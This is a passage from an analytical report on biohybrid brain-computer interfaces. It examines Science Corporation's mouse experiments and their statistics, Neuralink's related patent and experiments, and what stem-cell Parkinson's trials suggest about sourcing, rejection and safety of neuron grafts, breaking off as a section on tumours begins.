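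Hodak thinks the approach could eventually match the bandwidth of the fibres that join the brain's two hemispheres. There are roughly 200 million of those fibres, so a device with a million neurons would have one neuron for every 200 fibres. He writes of "millions of neurons", and the number of fibres isn't a direct measure of bandwidth, but matching that bandwidth is a distant ambition even on his figures.

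### From 520 electrodes to hundreds of thousands

The first human sensor has 520 electrodes, far too few for the full design. If Science spread them over the 90,000 neurons of the mouse implant, each electrode would have to record from about 170 neurons. It would pick up spikes from many cells at once, which would be hard to tell apart, and neurons midway between electrodes would be hard to detect.

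With 200,000 electrodes, the low end of "hundreds of thousands", the device would have nearly 400 times as many as the first sensor. They would also have to be much closer together. The mouse scaffold has about 4,700 wells per square millimetre, while BISC, the densest chip described so far, has about 1,300 electrodes in the same area. Each well would also need a light.

Brown and colleagues report that they and others have already made microLED displays with about the same spacing as the wells. They expect that lining up the lights with the wells would allow stimulation at close to the level of single cells. The scaffold used in mice is transparent, so light meant for one neuron could leak into the wells around it, though opaque walls might reduce this.

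A radio link like BISC's could not carry everything the electrodes record. With 100,000 electrodes, each sampled 30,000 times a second at 10 bits per sample, the device would produce 30 billion bits a second. BISC's link carries 100 million bits a second, according to Stanford Medicine's *Silicon Chips on the Brain*, so sending it all would take 300 such links.

The solution is probably to detect spikes on the chip and send only the identity of each neuron that fires. A 17-bit number can identify any of 100,000 neurons. At five spikes a second each, that comes to about 8.5 million bits a second, which would fit easily. This works much better if every neuron has its own electrode, because the chip then doesn't have to work out which cell a spike came from.

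Heat is a harder limit. The BISC team cites a guideline of 0.5 milliwatts per square millimetre, which would allow a 25-square-millimetre device to use 12.5 milliwatts. With 100,000 wells, each could use 0.125 microwatts (millionths of a watt).

The lights might use about a third of it. This assumes that each one lights a spot 10 micrometres wide at 1 milliwatt per square millimetre, turns 5% of its power into light, and flashes for 5 milliseconds five times a second. An amplifier that normally needs 1 microwatt would need about 0.06 microwatts if it could tolerate four times the noise, which would just fit within the remaining power. But the chip would also need power to detect the spikes and send them out. A device of this size might therefore overheat the brain without the smaller amplifiers Hodak mentioned.

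### Earlier devices with living neurons

The word "biohybrid" is older than this kind of BCI. Ceto and colleagues trace it to the mid-1980s, when researchers used it for devices containing living cells that release insulin.

The neurologist Philip Kennedy's neurotrophic electrode is the closest thing to a biohybrid BCI that has been implanted in people. The first version, from 1988, was a hollow glass cone with gold wires and a piece of nerve inside. The nerve encouraged fibres from nearby brain cells to grow into the cone, where the wires could record from them for up to 15 months. When researchers replaced the nerve with growth-promoting chemicals, fewer fibres grew in.

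According to Hodak, the first person to receive a purpose-built BCI, in 1996, had a version of this cone that used chemicals. Boufidis and colleagues describe another recipient, who was locked in, meaning conscious but almost completely paralysed. Their cone recorded stable signals for more than ten years. When researchers examined the tissue 13 years after the operation, they found nerve fibres in the tip and no sign of scarring.

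The results from Kennedy's electrode are good evidence that living tissue can keep an electrode working for a long time, though they come from very few people. They are weaker evidence for Science's design, because the patient's own neurons grew into Kennedy's device and doctors didn't have to keep any transplanted cells alive. The surgeon also had to push the cone into the cortex, so a million-neuron version would have the same problem as other piercing electrodes.

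D. Kacy Cullen's group at the University of Pennsylvania uses transplanted neurons. In *Development of optically controlled "living electrodes" with long-projecting axon tracts*, Adewole, Struzyna and colleagues (2021) grew living electrodes, which are neurons and their axons inside soft cylinders of hydrogel, a water-rich material. In the laboratory, they used light to stimulate the neurons and record from them. They also transplanted living electrodes into rats' cortex, where the cells survived and the team could record from them with light.

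A living electrode has already grown its axons when it is implanted, so it could reach a chosen target deep in the brain sooner than neurons that have to grow axons down from the surface. Boufidis and colleagues, who include Cullen, suggest using dopamine neurons for Parkinson's disease and inhibitory neurons for epilepsy. But the surgeon has to inject the cylinder into the brain, which Ceto and colleagues expect to cause more damage than letting the axons grow in by themselves.

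A third approach gathers axons into an artificial nerve. Sifringer, Fratzl and colleagues want to send visual information to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, in people whose optic nerve no longer works. The implant in their paper, *An implantable biohybrid nerve model towards synaptic deep brain stimulation*, has 16 wells, each with an electrode and one or two balls of about 800 neurons. Narrow channels keep the cell bodies in the wells and guide up to 1,200 axons into a shared bundle about 3 millimetres long.

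The team tested in a dish whether the 16 channels stayed separate. They stimulated each one 250 times and tracked where the spikes went. After 110 days in culture, only 7 of the 16 produced a response in the shared nerve. Some spikes also entered neighbouring wells, and some went only there. In two younger cultures, only 1 and 6 of the 16 channels produced a response in the nerve.

When the researchers stimulated the nerve itself, spikes travelled back into 13 of the wells. So most of the wells had a working connection to the nerve, even though fewer than half could send a signal into it. Science's device has a different layout and uses light, so it won't necessarily have the same problem. But the result shows why a device can have far fewer working channels than electrodes or neurons.

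### What Neuralink's patent covers

Neuralink's patent, granted on 17 November 2026, describes a layer of neurons laid loosely over the cortex, called "layer zero" because it sits above the cortex's first layer. In the main version, the neurons carry a gene that makes them glow when they are active. A camera above the layer reads their activity, and a light makes them fire. Science's design instead gives each neuron a fixed place with its own electrode. This should record spike timing more precisely, because the glow usually fades much more slowly than a spike.

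The camera can be an implant instead of a bulky microscope. *A subdural CMOS optical device for bidirectional neural interfacing* (2024) describes one less than 0.2 millimetres thick, which is thin enough to fit under the membrane that surrounds a primate's brain. It can both image glowing neurons and stimulate them with light.

A patent's legal reach depends on its claims, the numbered statements at the end. In general, a product infringes a claim only if it includes every element that the claim lists. Inside BCI reports that this patent has 18 claims, five of which are independent, meaning that they stand alone. Claim 1 requires all of the following:

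- neurons from outside the body, grafted onto the cortex, that grow into the brain
- a camera that reads from the graft
- a light source that writes to it
- circuitry that connects the camera and the light source.

Science's published design has no camera, so it doesn't seem to fall under claim 1. The other independent claims are shorter, and some are closer to what Science wants to build.

| Independent claim | Does Science's published design match? |
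|---|---|
| Claim 1: camera, light source and circuitry | Apparently not, because it has no camera |
| Graft read with a camera | Apparently not, for the same reason |
| Graft written to with light | Possibly, because it uses microLEDs |
| Cells tethered to electrodes (two claims) | Unclear |

The claim about writing with light looks like the most serious one for Science Corporation, though much depends on its exact wording. The two electrode claims may depend on the meaning of "tethered". It could mean chemically attached to an electrode, which might not describe Science's neurons, since they sit in wells. But the company describes its neurons as "anchored to the device", and Neuralink's lawyers would probably quote that.

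Neuralink originally sought much broader coverage. According to Inside BCI, the first claim in its 2023 patent application covered any neurons grafted onto the cortex that responded measurably to external stimulation. Science would have found that claim very hard to avoid.

Hodak and Mardinly's names on the patent don't give their company, Science, any right to use it, because Neuralink owns it. Their names may also make the patent harder for Science to challenge, because US courts often prevent inventors who have signed over a patent from later arguing that it is invalid, and this can extend to companies they run. There are exceptions, and Science could still ask the patent office to review the claims.

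Science has patents of its own. Trea's *Alan R. Mardinly* lists one called "Neural interface device", granted in July 2024, and applications for genetically engineered cells, including cells meant to provoke less of an immune response. These might give Science something to bargain with, since a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. But they wouldn't protect Science from Neuralink's claims, because owning a patent doesn't give a company permission to use anyone else's invention.

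The patent is unlikely to stop a first human test. US law generally allows companies to use patented inventions to gather data for the FDA, so the greater risk would come when Science tried to sell a device. US patents usually last 20 years from the full application, so this one would expire in about 2042, and a biohybrid product could well reach the market before then. It is unknown whether Neuralink would sue, offer a licence or do nothing, and no court has interpreted the patent's claims.

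## What have the experiments in mice shown?

Mice can learn to notice when light activates a layer of transplanted neurons on top of their brains. In the one experiment Science has published on this, five of nine mice with the implant learned to report the light. This is fairly good evidence that a graft can pass a simple signal into the brain. The company hasn't published any test of the reverse, using electrodes to read the brain's activity through the graft.

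### Putting the neurons on the brain

Brown and colleagues took neurons from the cortex of mouse embryos about 15 days after conception and loaded roughly 90,000 of them into each implant's honeycomb scaffold. Few inhibitory neurons have reached the cortex at that age, so most of these were probably excitatory, meaning they make the cells they connect to more likely to fire.

The team removed a 5-millimetre disc of skull from above the area that processes touch, cut away the dura, and pressed the scaffold onto the brain with the cells facing down. They sealed the hole with a glass coverslip and could watch the neurons through it with a two-photon microscope, which can image glowing cells a short way into living tissue.

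The donor embryos and the recipient mice came from the same inbred strain, so they were almost genetically identical. The recipients' immune systems were therefore unlikely to attack the graft, and the mice needed no drugs to prevent rejection.

A human device would need a different source of cells, which could change the results. *Integrating living biomaterials into neuroelectronic systems* (Hong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that neurons taken from embryos form connections quickly and are relatively cheap, but researchers can't multiply them in the laboratory. Neurons made from stem cells usually cost more and take longer to prepare. Brown and colleagues accept that their choice of cells may have been a key reason the grafts survived.

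### How many neurons survived?

Three weeks after surgery, an average of 52% of the wells across 13 implants held a labelled neuron. About 77% had held a cell the day after loading, but the two percentages measure different things, so their ratio is not the neurons' survival rate.

The 77% and 52% figures come from different scaffolds because the team had to kill the cells to count the filled wells reliably. The 77% includes any cell with a nucleus, while the 52% includes only neurons that had taken up the virus and made its fluorescent protein, so a well holding a healthy neuron that didn't glow would have looked empty.

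Because of these differences, the true survival rate could be higher or lower. If only 80% of the living neurons glowed, then about 65% of the wells held a living neuron, and survival was about 84%. If the implanted scaffolds started out 90% full and every living neuron glowed, survival was about 58%.

Assuming one neuron per well, at least 52% of the neurons in these implants must have survived, even if every well had been full at the start. Brown and colleagues write that fewer than 25% of neurons grafted into the brain and spinal cord typically survive, so theirs did well by comparison. They think it helped that their graft was only one cell thick and that they hadn't pushed a needle through the brain's blood vessels.

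The results varied a lot between implants, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The team also saw neurons in the wells months after surgery but didn't count them. To measure survival properly, researchers could load donor neurons that already glow and count them in the same scaffold before and after surgery.

### Did the neurons connect to the brain?

In three mice, the team gave the grafted neurons a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. Three weeks after surgery, the neurons were active while the mice ran on a treadmill. This shows the cells were alive and working, but it isn't good evidence that they were connected to the brain, because neurons also fire spontaneously in a dish.

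Microscope images show a dense web of fibres from the graft about 50 micrometres below the scaffold. In some animals, the team also found a few axons much deeper in the cortex.

The researchers couldn't examine this growth systematically because the implants stuck to the brain. When they removed the scaffolds after the animals died, the scaffolds often broke and tore out large chunks of cortex. This is a concern for any patient who might need a device removed. The torn tissue contained blood vessels, and many neurons were still in their wells.

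The damage makes it hard to judge how much the implant harms the brain. Science Corporation writes on its biohybrid page that the design "integrates without damaging the brain". That may be true of the growing fibres, but the mouse study didn't measure scarring or the loss of the brain's own neurons under the scaffold.

### The task

The behavioural experiment tested whether a mouse could tell that its graft was active. The team fixed a short optical connector to the glass above the scaffold, covered the rest of the implant with dark cement, and trained thirsty mice to work for water.

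The training took place in a small box with three holes in one wall, each of which detected the mouse's nose. It had three phases:

1. The mouse learned to get water from the left and right holes.
2. It learned to poke its nose into the centre hole before going to either side.
3. It learned to choose a side according to whether the light had activated the graft.

In the final phase, the mouse started each trial by poking the centre hole. On some trials, the fibre then delivered ten pulses of blue light to the graft over about half a second. To get water, the mouse had to go left if there had been light and right if there had not.

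A mouse might have solved the task by seeing light leak from its own head, so bright lights in the centre hole came on in every trial to prevent this. The software also changed the mix of trials if a mouse favoured one side, so that it couldn't do well by always choosing that side.

### What counted as learning

A mouse that always goes left will catch every light pulse, but it will also report light when there was none. The researchers therefore used a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the hit rate H (how often the mouse goes left after light) with the false-alarm rate F (how often it goes left without light):

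d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. A mouse that ignores the light has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, so its d′ is 0 no matter how much it prefers one side.

To pass, a mouse needed a d′ above 1.25 in two sessions in a row. For example, a mouse with 80% hits and 34% false alarms just passes:

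d′ = Z(0.80) − Z(0.34) = 0.84 − (−0.41) = 1.25

(The exact value is 1.254.) If half the trials had light, this mouse would be right 73% of the time. So the mice didn't have to be very accurate, but a mouse that guessed was extremely unlikely to pass. With 50 trials of each kind, a guessing mouse's d′ has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so it would have to score five standard deviations above chance twice in a row.

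Sessions lasted 30 minutes or about 100 trials. Any mouse that hadn't passed after 21 sessions counted as a failure.

### The results

The experiment had five groups. The nine biohybrid mice had scaffolds full of neurons with an opsin. Seven positive controls had no graft. Instead, the team had injected their brains with a virus carrying an opsin gene, which made some of their own neurons respond to light.

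The other three groups tested whether mice could pass without a light-sensitive graft. In one, the team injected the brain with a virus that makes neurons glow but not respond to light. Another received empty scaffolds that had soaked in the opsin virus, and the last received scaffolds with neurons but no virus.

| Group | Light-sensitive neurons | Mice that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Biohybrid implant | in the graft | 5 of 9 |
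| Positive control | in the mouse's own brain | 6 of 7 |
| Brain injection without an opsin | none | 0 of 4 |
| Empty scaffold with opsin virus | none seen | 0 of 4 |
| Scaffold with neurons but no virus | none | 0 of 4 |

Among the mice that passed, the biohybrid mice took 9.6 days on average and the positive controls took 9.5. These averages leave out the mice that never learned, so they don't show that the two groups were equally good at the task overall.

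The team checked that the mice had light-sensitive neurons before training them. The success rate of five in nine therefore applies only to mice whose grafts had already taken, and the rate among all mice that had the surgery may be lower.

### Was it the graft?

The five successful mice almost certainly noticed something about the light. The controls have to show that they noticed it through the graft rather than through heat, sound or some other cue.

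The control group had only four mice. Even if 40% of mice could pass without a light-sensitive graft, all four would fail about 13% of the time.

Fisher's exact test gives a better comparison. Brown and colleagues don't report it for the biohybrid mice against the scaffold controls, but it is easy to calculate from their counts. Five of the nine biohybrid mice passed, and none of the four that received an empty scaffold did. There are 1,287 ways to choose five mice from 13, and in 126 of them all five come from the biohybrid group. If the graft made no difference and five mice were going to pass anyway, the probability of this result would therefore be about 0.1. It stays at about 0.1 when the test also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is not statistically significant.

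The comparison with the four mice that had neurons but no virus gives the same figure. Combining the two scaffold control groups makes the comparison five of nine against none of eight, and lowers the probability to about 0.03. This is reasonable evidence that a light-sensitive graft helps, but it depends on combining two groups that test different explanations. If each control group had included four more mice that also failed, each comparison would have reached 0.03 by itself.

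The researchers report a significant difference across all five groups (p < 0.005). But that comparison includes the positive controls, which had no graft and passed easily, so it shows only that the groups weren't all alike. It doesn't show that the biohybrid mice did better than the scaffold controls.

Small groups also weaken the comparison between the biohybrid mice and the positive controls. Five of nine biohybrid mice passed, compared with six of seven controls. The team found no significant difference (p = 0.3), but this doesn't show that the implant works as well as light-sensitive neurons in the brain itself. Even if only three of the nine biohybrid mice had passed, the team would still have found no significant difference with the same test (p of about 0.06). The data are compatible with a true success rate for the implant between about 21% and 86%.

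### Could the virus have reached the brain?

The main alternative explanation is that the virus escaped from the scaffold and made some of the mouse's own neurons light-sensitive. The team washed each scaffold before surgery to prevent this, and used the mice with empty, virus-soaked scaffolds to check whether the washing worked. None of those mice passed, and the team saw no glowing cells in their brains.

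This control may not match the biohybrid mice perfectly. In some animals with grafts, the team found a few glowing cell bodies in the upper cortex. These could be grafted neurons that had moved out of their wells or brain cells that the virus had infected. A scaffold packed with cells might also retain more virus than an empty one, or release some when cells die.

Brown and colleagues argue that any infected cells were too few to matter, because the mice with empty scaffolds couldn't do the task. But if those mice had no infected cells, their failure doesn't show how well a mouse would do with a few. The researchers also cite earlier work in which mice could detect the activation of as few as several hundred neurons.

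Leaked virus still seems less likely than the graft to explain the results. The graft held tens of thousands of light-sensitive neurons with fibres in the cortex, while the team only occasionally found glowing cell bodies in the brain itself. A follow-up experiment could settle the question by using donor neurons that carry the opsin gene from birth and so need no virus. The team could also repeat the task in the same mice with a colour of light that the opsin barely absorbs. If the mice then failed, that would rule out most cues from heat or sound.

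### What did the mice detect?

The mice only had to notice that something had happened, which is much easier than telling one pattern of activity from another. If all the labelled neurons in an average implant fired once per pulse, ten pulses would produce about 600,000 spikes. The real number is unknown, partly because the fibre was only 0.4 millimetres wide, so its light may not have reached the whole scaffold.

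A signal that large could get through even if the graft was poorly connected. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment therefore doesn't show how well the neurons had integrated with the brain. Some of the best mice could still do the task when the team cut the light's power from 5 milliwatts to 1, but they didn't test this systematically. Finding the weakest light each mouse could detect would be a fairly simple way to compare grafts.

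The researchers acknowledge that the signal may not have passed through synapses. For example, thousands of neurons firing together could release enough potassium into the surrounding fluid to make nearby brain cells more excitable. A biohybrid device that worked this way could signal that something was happening, but it would be much too imprecise for the detailed communication Science Corporation wants.

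Researchers could test for synapses by recording from individual brain cells while activating the graft. A response within a few milliseconds that disappears when a drug blocks synapses would be strong evidence.

### How much information got through?

The nine biohybrid mice averaged 0.25 bits per second in their best sessions, with a standard deviation of 0.24. This average includes the four mice that never passed.

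The researchers cite a standard formula by Wolpaw for these figures. For a choice between two options, a mouse that is right with probability p conveys this many bits per trial:

B = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A mouse that is right 73% of the time conveys about 0.16 bits per trial, and one that is always right conveys 1 bit. Dividing by the length of a trial in seconds gives bits per second.

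The formula printed in the preprint has p where Wolpaw's has 1 + p log₂ p, which raises the result for the same mouse from 0.16 to 0.22 bits. This may be only a typing error, but if the team used the printed version in its analysis, the published bit rates are somewhat too high.

The figures also count only the time during trials. A mouse that did 100 trials in a 30-minute session without a mistake would convey at most 100 bits, or about 0.06 bits per second over the whole session.

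These results give little information about the implant's capacity. Each trial has only two possible answers, so a perfect implant and a barely adequate one could get the same score. A mouse also gets a higher score if it runs to the water faster.

### Why did four mice fail?

The number of visible light-sensitive neurons doesn't explain why some mice failed. Mice that passed and those that failed had similar fractions of labelled wells (p > 0.9).

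The failures may have come from differences in how well the fibres connected to the brain, which the team couldn't measure. The fibre may also have lit a poor part of some grafts. Some mice may have been bad at the task, since one of the seven positive controls failed too.

A surgeon implanting the device in a person would want to know early whether the graft had worked. In these mice, even a count of healthy, light-sensitive neurons under a microscope didn't predict success.

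### Neuralink's mice

The experiments behind Neuralink's patent used a simpler graft, without wells to hold the cells in place. The researchers dropped loose neurons from mouse embryos onto the cortex and sealed a window over them. According to Inside BCI, the layer doubled in thickness over two weeks, then stopped growing. Its neurons fired together in slow waves at first, but by about four weeks their activity resembled that of ordinary cortex.

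The most important result concerns reading from the brain, which Science's published study didn't test. The Neuralink team gave the neurons a protein that glows when they are active and watched them through a microscope. In each session, the researchers picked four neurons and divided them into two groups. The difference between the groups' average activity controlled the pitch of a tone:

cursor = average activity of group 1 − average activity of group 2

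The mouse got water if it pushed the tone past a target within 30 seconds. It couldn't succeed just by making the whole graft more active, because that would raise both averages. It also had to bring the tone back down before it could start another trial.

Eleven mice with grafts did this task, and as a group they beat chance by the third day of training. Nine ordinary mice, which used neurons in their own cortex, first beat chance on the fourth day. When the team replaced the live tone with a recording from an earlier session, the mice with grafts fell back to chance as a group, although two still did well. This suggests that most of the mice were using the sound to learn how to control the grafted cells.

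The mice's control of the graft's neurons is good evidence that signals from a mouse's brain can reach a graft on its surface. The mice may have controlled the neurons indirectly, for instance by making a small movement that the researchers didn't notice, but even then the graft must have received a signal related to the movement. The Neuralink team also found proteins typical of synapses where the graft's fibres met the brain's cells. This makes it more likely that synapses formed, though the presence of these proteins doesn't show that the synapses work.

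The test of sending signals into the brain was less successful. The team made the grafted neurons light-sensitive and trained seven mice to detect the light. Inside BCI reports that three of them passed, after 21 days on average. The positive controls, which had light-sensitive neurons in their own brains, all passed, in about 11 days on average. None of the five mice without an opsin, the protein that makes neurons light-sensitive, passed.

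Science's mice seem to have done better, since five of nine passed in less than half the time. They also had to meet a stricter standard, because Neuralink's mice needed a d′ of only 1. But the groups are too small to show a real difference in success rates. Neuralink's patent application also describes the task in one place as a choice between left and right and in another as a choice between licking and not licking, so the two experiments may not be directly comparable.

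The Neuralink team blamed its failures on how few neurons took up the opsin gene. In a dish, only about 11% of cells took up a gene by the same method. Science's results weaken this explanation, because four of its nine mice failed even though far more of their grafted neurons were light-sensitive.

Neuralink's experiment still helps Science's case by ruling out one explanation, a leaking virus, for why its three mice passed. The team put the gene into the neurons with an electric pulse instead of a virus, and destroyed any leftover DNA before surgery.

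The two experiments are more convincing together than separately. If the grafts made no difference, the chance that all five of Science's successes would be in the biohybrid mice, and none in the eight scaffold controls, is about 2%. The chance that all three of Neuralink's would be in its graft group, and none in the five mice without an opsin, is about 16%. The chance of both is about 0.3%. The main weakness of this calculation is that Neuralink's five control mice had no graft, so comparison with them can rule out cues such as heat and sound but not an effect of the graft itself. Some researchers, including Hodak and Mardinly, also worked on both experiments, so an independent laboratory should still repeat them.

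### Reading with electrodes

Neuralink's experiments in mice showed that a microscope can read neural activity from a graft. Science wants to use electrodes instead, but the scaffold in its mouse study had no electrodes or microLEDs. The study therefore couldn't test whether an electrode in a well can detect its neuron's spikes inside a living animal, or whether those spikes contain useful information from the brain.

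Experiments with organoids, small balls of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, offer some encouraging evidence. Hong and colleagues describe work in which electrodes recorded from a transplanted organoid and the cortex beside it. Organoids that had connected to the brain responded when the animal received sensory stimulation. So electrodes can pick up brain signals that have passed into a graft, but these recordings didn't come from single neurons in separate wells.

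### Human cells and newer results

Science has not published a test of human neurons in its device. The Neuralink team put human neurons, made from stem cells, on the brains of mice. It reported a massive immune response around the implant and concluded that mice need drugs that suppress the immune system before they can accept such a graft. This result is a reason for caution, but a mouse's immune system will probably react more strongly to human cells than a person's would.

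Other evidence suggests that human neurons can connect to an animal's brain. In its 2024 essay, Science Corporation cites work by Blake Byers at Stanford, who turned skin cells from a patient with Parkinson's disease into neurons and transplanted them into a rat. When he activated the graft, distant parts of the rat's brain became active. But he put the neurons inside the brain, so they didn't have to grow in from the surface.

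Science doesn't appear to have published any animal results since the mouse study. There are no published tests in a larger animal, where the fibres would have to grow through a thicker cortex, or of a complete device with its own lights and electrodes. Brown and colleagues posted the mouse study as a preprint in November 2024, and according to Inside BCI, it had still not been peer reviewed two years later.

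The company probably knows more than it has published. In an essay released with the preprint, it called the work an early feasibility study and "only a small part of what we've done". The essay includes a picture of grafted neurons that have sent a long bundle of axons around the side of a brain, which would be far more growth than the preprint describes. But it doesn't report how many animals were involved, how often this happened, or whether the axons carried any signals.

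## What must be solved before living neurons can go into a patient?

Doctors have already put lab-grown human neurons into the brains of several dozen people with Parkinson's disease, and the cells themselves have caused few serious problems, which makes a human graft look feasible. But surgeons injected those cells through a needle, with no electronics attached. A device that fuses with the brain raises problems that did not arise in the Parkinson's trials, and the worst is probably how to remove it.

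### Where the neurons would come from

Brown and colleagues used neurons from mouse embryos of the recipients' own strain, which they say is not an option for people. The nearest human equivalent is tissue from aborted fetuses, which a team at Lund University in Sweden transplanted into two people with Parkinson's in the late 1980s. Nakanishi, Yamakado and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy* that ethical objections and short supply held this approach back. In one recent European trial, each side of a patient's brain needed tissue from three fetuses.

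Stem cells avoid the supply problem because they can multiply almost without limit. Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo a few days old. Researchers make induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells by returning ordinary adult cells, such as skin cells, to an embryo-like state. To turn either type into neurons, technicians add chemical signals in the order a developing brain would produce them, and different signals produce different kinds of neuron. Science Corporation writes that its cells descend from a donor's fibroblast, a cell found in skin and other connective tissue, so it seems to be using iPS cells.

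Human cortical neurons take many months to form working circuits, while a mouse's take only weeks. Human neurons mature at roughly the same pace even after being transplanted into a mouse. Science's mice could begin the final preparations for training three to four weeks after surgery, but a patient might wait most of a year to find out whether the device worked.

The company could let the neurons mature longer before surgery, but older neurons generally survive transplantation less well. The Parkinson's trials therefore use progenitors, immature cells that finish developing inside the brain. The drawback is that some progenitors can still divide.

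Adding support cells might help. Cruz, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Astrocyte Enrichment of 3D Cortical Constructs Enhances Brain Repair*, grew human cortical progenitors with and without mouse astrocytes, then injected 100,000 cells into the motor cortex of young mice with almost no immune system. With astrocytes, more of the human cells had begun to mature, but more were also still dividing. In other mice, the team implanted small three-dimensional clumps of these cells and found working connections between the clumps and the brain. Science Corporation would have to find space for astrocytes, because its scaffold holds one cell per well and each well occupied by an astrocyte would be a lost channel.

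Making the cells to medical standards is a large job. The company has to show that each batch is sterile, contains the right cells and has almost no leftover stem cells. In April, *Max Hodak's Science Corp. is preparing to place its first sensor* described this work as one of the company's two main tasks, along with building prototypes.

Loading the cells into electronics makes the testing harder. Brown and colleagues had to kill the neurons to count the filled wells reliably, which nobody can do to a device meant for a patient. The chip's own electrodes might be able to show before surgery how many wells contain a neuron that fires. The company also can't sterilise a finished device with heat or radiation, so it would have to keep everything sterile from the start. A chip full of maturing neurons would be hard to freeze, so each chip might have to reach the operating theatre on a fixed day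 with its neurons alive.

A less obvious risk is that the stem cells may have acquired harmful mutations over their long history. Hodak wrote in late 2024 that the company had been editing its cell line for two years. Each round of editing usually means growing a new colony from a single cell, and cells with a mutation that speeds up their growth tend to outgrow the others. Some of these mutations also occur in cancers. The standard remedy is to sequence the finished line's genome, then freeze a large stock of its cells.

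### What the Parkinson's trials found

Parkinson's disease kills neurons in the midbrain that release dopamine in the putamen, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. In the recent trials, surgeons injected dopamine-neuron progenitors into the putamen on both sides of the brain.

The Kyoto trial used iPS cells from a healthy donor in seven people aged 50 to 69. Twelve people took part in the first trial of bemdaneprocel, which the American company BlueRock Therapeutics makes from embryonic stem cells. The South Korean company S.Biomedics also treated 12 people. *Human embryonic stem cell-derived dopaminergic cells for Parkinson's disease* (Paul, Bjartmarz and colleagues, 2026) reports on a fourth trial, STEM-PD, with eight people in Sweden and Britain. *Stem cell treatments and Parkinson's disease* lists the STEM-PD doses.

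The last column below shows the change in a standard score for movement problems, measured while patients were off their medicine. A negative number is an improvement.

| Trial | Patients | Cells per side | Drugs against rejection | Change in movement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 7 | 2.1–2.6 or 5.3–5.5 million | tacrolimus for 15 months | −9.5 on average at 24 months |
| Bemdaneprocel | 12 | 0.9 or 2.7 million | three drugs, for up to 12 months | −8.6 (low dose) and −23.0 (high) at 18 months |
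| S.Biomedics | 12 | 3.15 or 6.3 million | three drugs, for up to 12 months | −12.7 (low) and −15.5 (high) at 12 months |
| STEM-PD | 8 | 3.54 or 7.08 million | several drugs over 12 months | median −3 (low) and +9 (high) at 12 months |

Individual patients' results varied a lot around the averages. In the Kyoto trial, four of the six patients whose scores counted improved, three of them by at least 30%. In STEM-PD's high-dose group, only one of the three surviving patients improved, although the group also cut its medicine by more than a quarter.

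None of these four trials had a control group, which matters because early transplants of fetal tissue also looked promising until double-blind trials in the 1990s failed to confirm the benefit. The grafts also caused uncontrollable movements in some patients. According to *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* (2026), bemdaneprocel is now in a phase 3 trial in which some patients have sham surgery. That comparison will make its results much more informative. Japan conditionally approved the Kyoto cells in March 2026, which lets Sumitomo Pharma sell them as Amchepry while it collects more evidence. American trials of the same cells are under way.

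The safety results are more useful to Science than the movement scores, because its first device would probably hold different neurons and would be placed somewhere else. They are good but not perfect. *The translational journey of human pluripotent stem cells* reports that bemdaneprocel caused no surgery-related problems in its first patients, but Nakanishi and colleagues list seizures that followed the surgery and stopped after two months of treatment. One S.Biomedics patient had a bleed in the brain. In STEM-PD, one of the 80 needle tracks bled slightly, without symptoms.

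Cell survival is a bigger worry. In monkeys, only about 1 to 2% of transplanted cells survive and become dopamine neurons. A surgeon can make up for this by injecting several million cells, but a device with one neuron per well has no spares. If only 2% of its neurons survived, a chip with 100,000 wells would have 2,000 working channels. The neurons in Science's mice survived far better, but it is unknown whether human cells would.

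### Stopping the immune system from killing the graft

Almost every cell carries HLA proteins, which display fragments of whatever the cell is making. The immune system's T cells inspect these fragments and attack cells whose HLA proteins differ from the patient's own. The brain is less exposed to these attacks than most organs, but a graft on its surface may be more exposed than one deep inside, because the membranes around the brain contain many immune cells.

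The simplest remedy is to suppress the whole immune system with drugs, as transplant patients already do. These drugs seem to work, and imaging suggests that bemdaneprocel's cells survived after patients stopped taking them. But some fetal grafts in earlier trials appear to have been rejected after the drugs were stopped, so a year of treatment may not always be enough.

The drugs have also done more harm than the cells. One STEM-PD patient, who was taking three of the drugs, died ten weeks after surgery from a fungal lung infection that spread to the brain. Paul and colleagues classed 164 of the trial's 373 non-serious problems as at least possibly related to the drugs, and only two as possibly related to the cells. One death among the 39 people in the four trials is a high risk for an experiment that may not help the participant. The Kyoto team used a single drug and its patients had no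 serious infections, so its approach is the better model for a first biohybrid patient.

Matching the donor to the patient should make rejection milder. The Kyoto donor has two copies of the same common set of HLA genes, so the cells match about 17% of Japanese people, according to *A new dawn for Parkinson's disease*. Among only seven patients, all given cells from this one donor line, unmatched patients did about as well as matched ones, though their immune cells reacted more strongly to the donor's cells in laboratory tests.

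A company can also make the neurons from the patient's own cells. Two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and McLean, are running such trials for Parkinson's. Hodak rejects this approach for a product because it would take many months and cost over $1 million per patient. Science Corporation has just raised $400 million, though, so it could afford that for a first patient. The stronger objection is that the company would have to repeat its gene edits on every patient's cells, and would learn less from the test about the donor cells it wants to sell. *Clinical trial highlights* adds that cells from someone with Parkinson's may do less well, because they carry whatever made that person vulnerable to the disease.

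Science wants a line of donor cells that the immune system can't recognise. The usual method is to delete two genes that cells need to display HLA proteins. This hides the cells from T cells, but natural killer cells attack cells that lack HLA. Researchers therefore often make the cells produce extra CD47, a protein that signals immune cells not to attack.

The best human evidence for this method comes from diabetes. Surgeons in Uppsala put edited insulin-producing cells from a deceased donor into the forearm of a man with type 1 diabetes, who took no anti-rejection drugs. In 2025 the team reported that the fully edited cells were still alive and making insulin after 12 weeks, while his immune system had killed incompletely edited cells. This result comes from one person, and neurons on the brain might fare differently. A sensible first biohybrid trial might use edited cells with a short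 course of a single anti-rejection drug.

### Tumours

A graft can grow out of control if a leftover stem cell forms a teratoma, a tumour made of several kinds of tissue, or if a progenitor keeps dividing.

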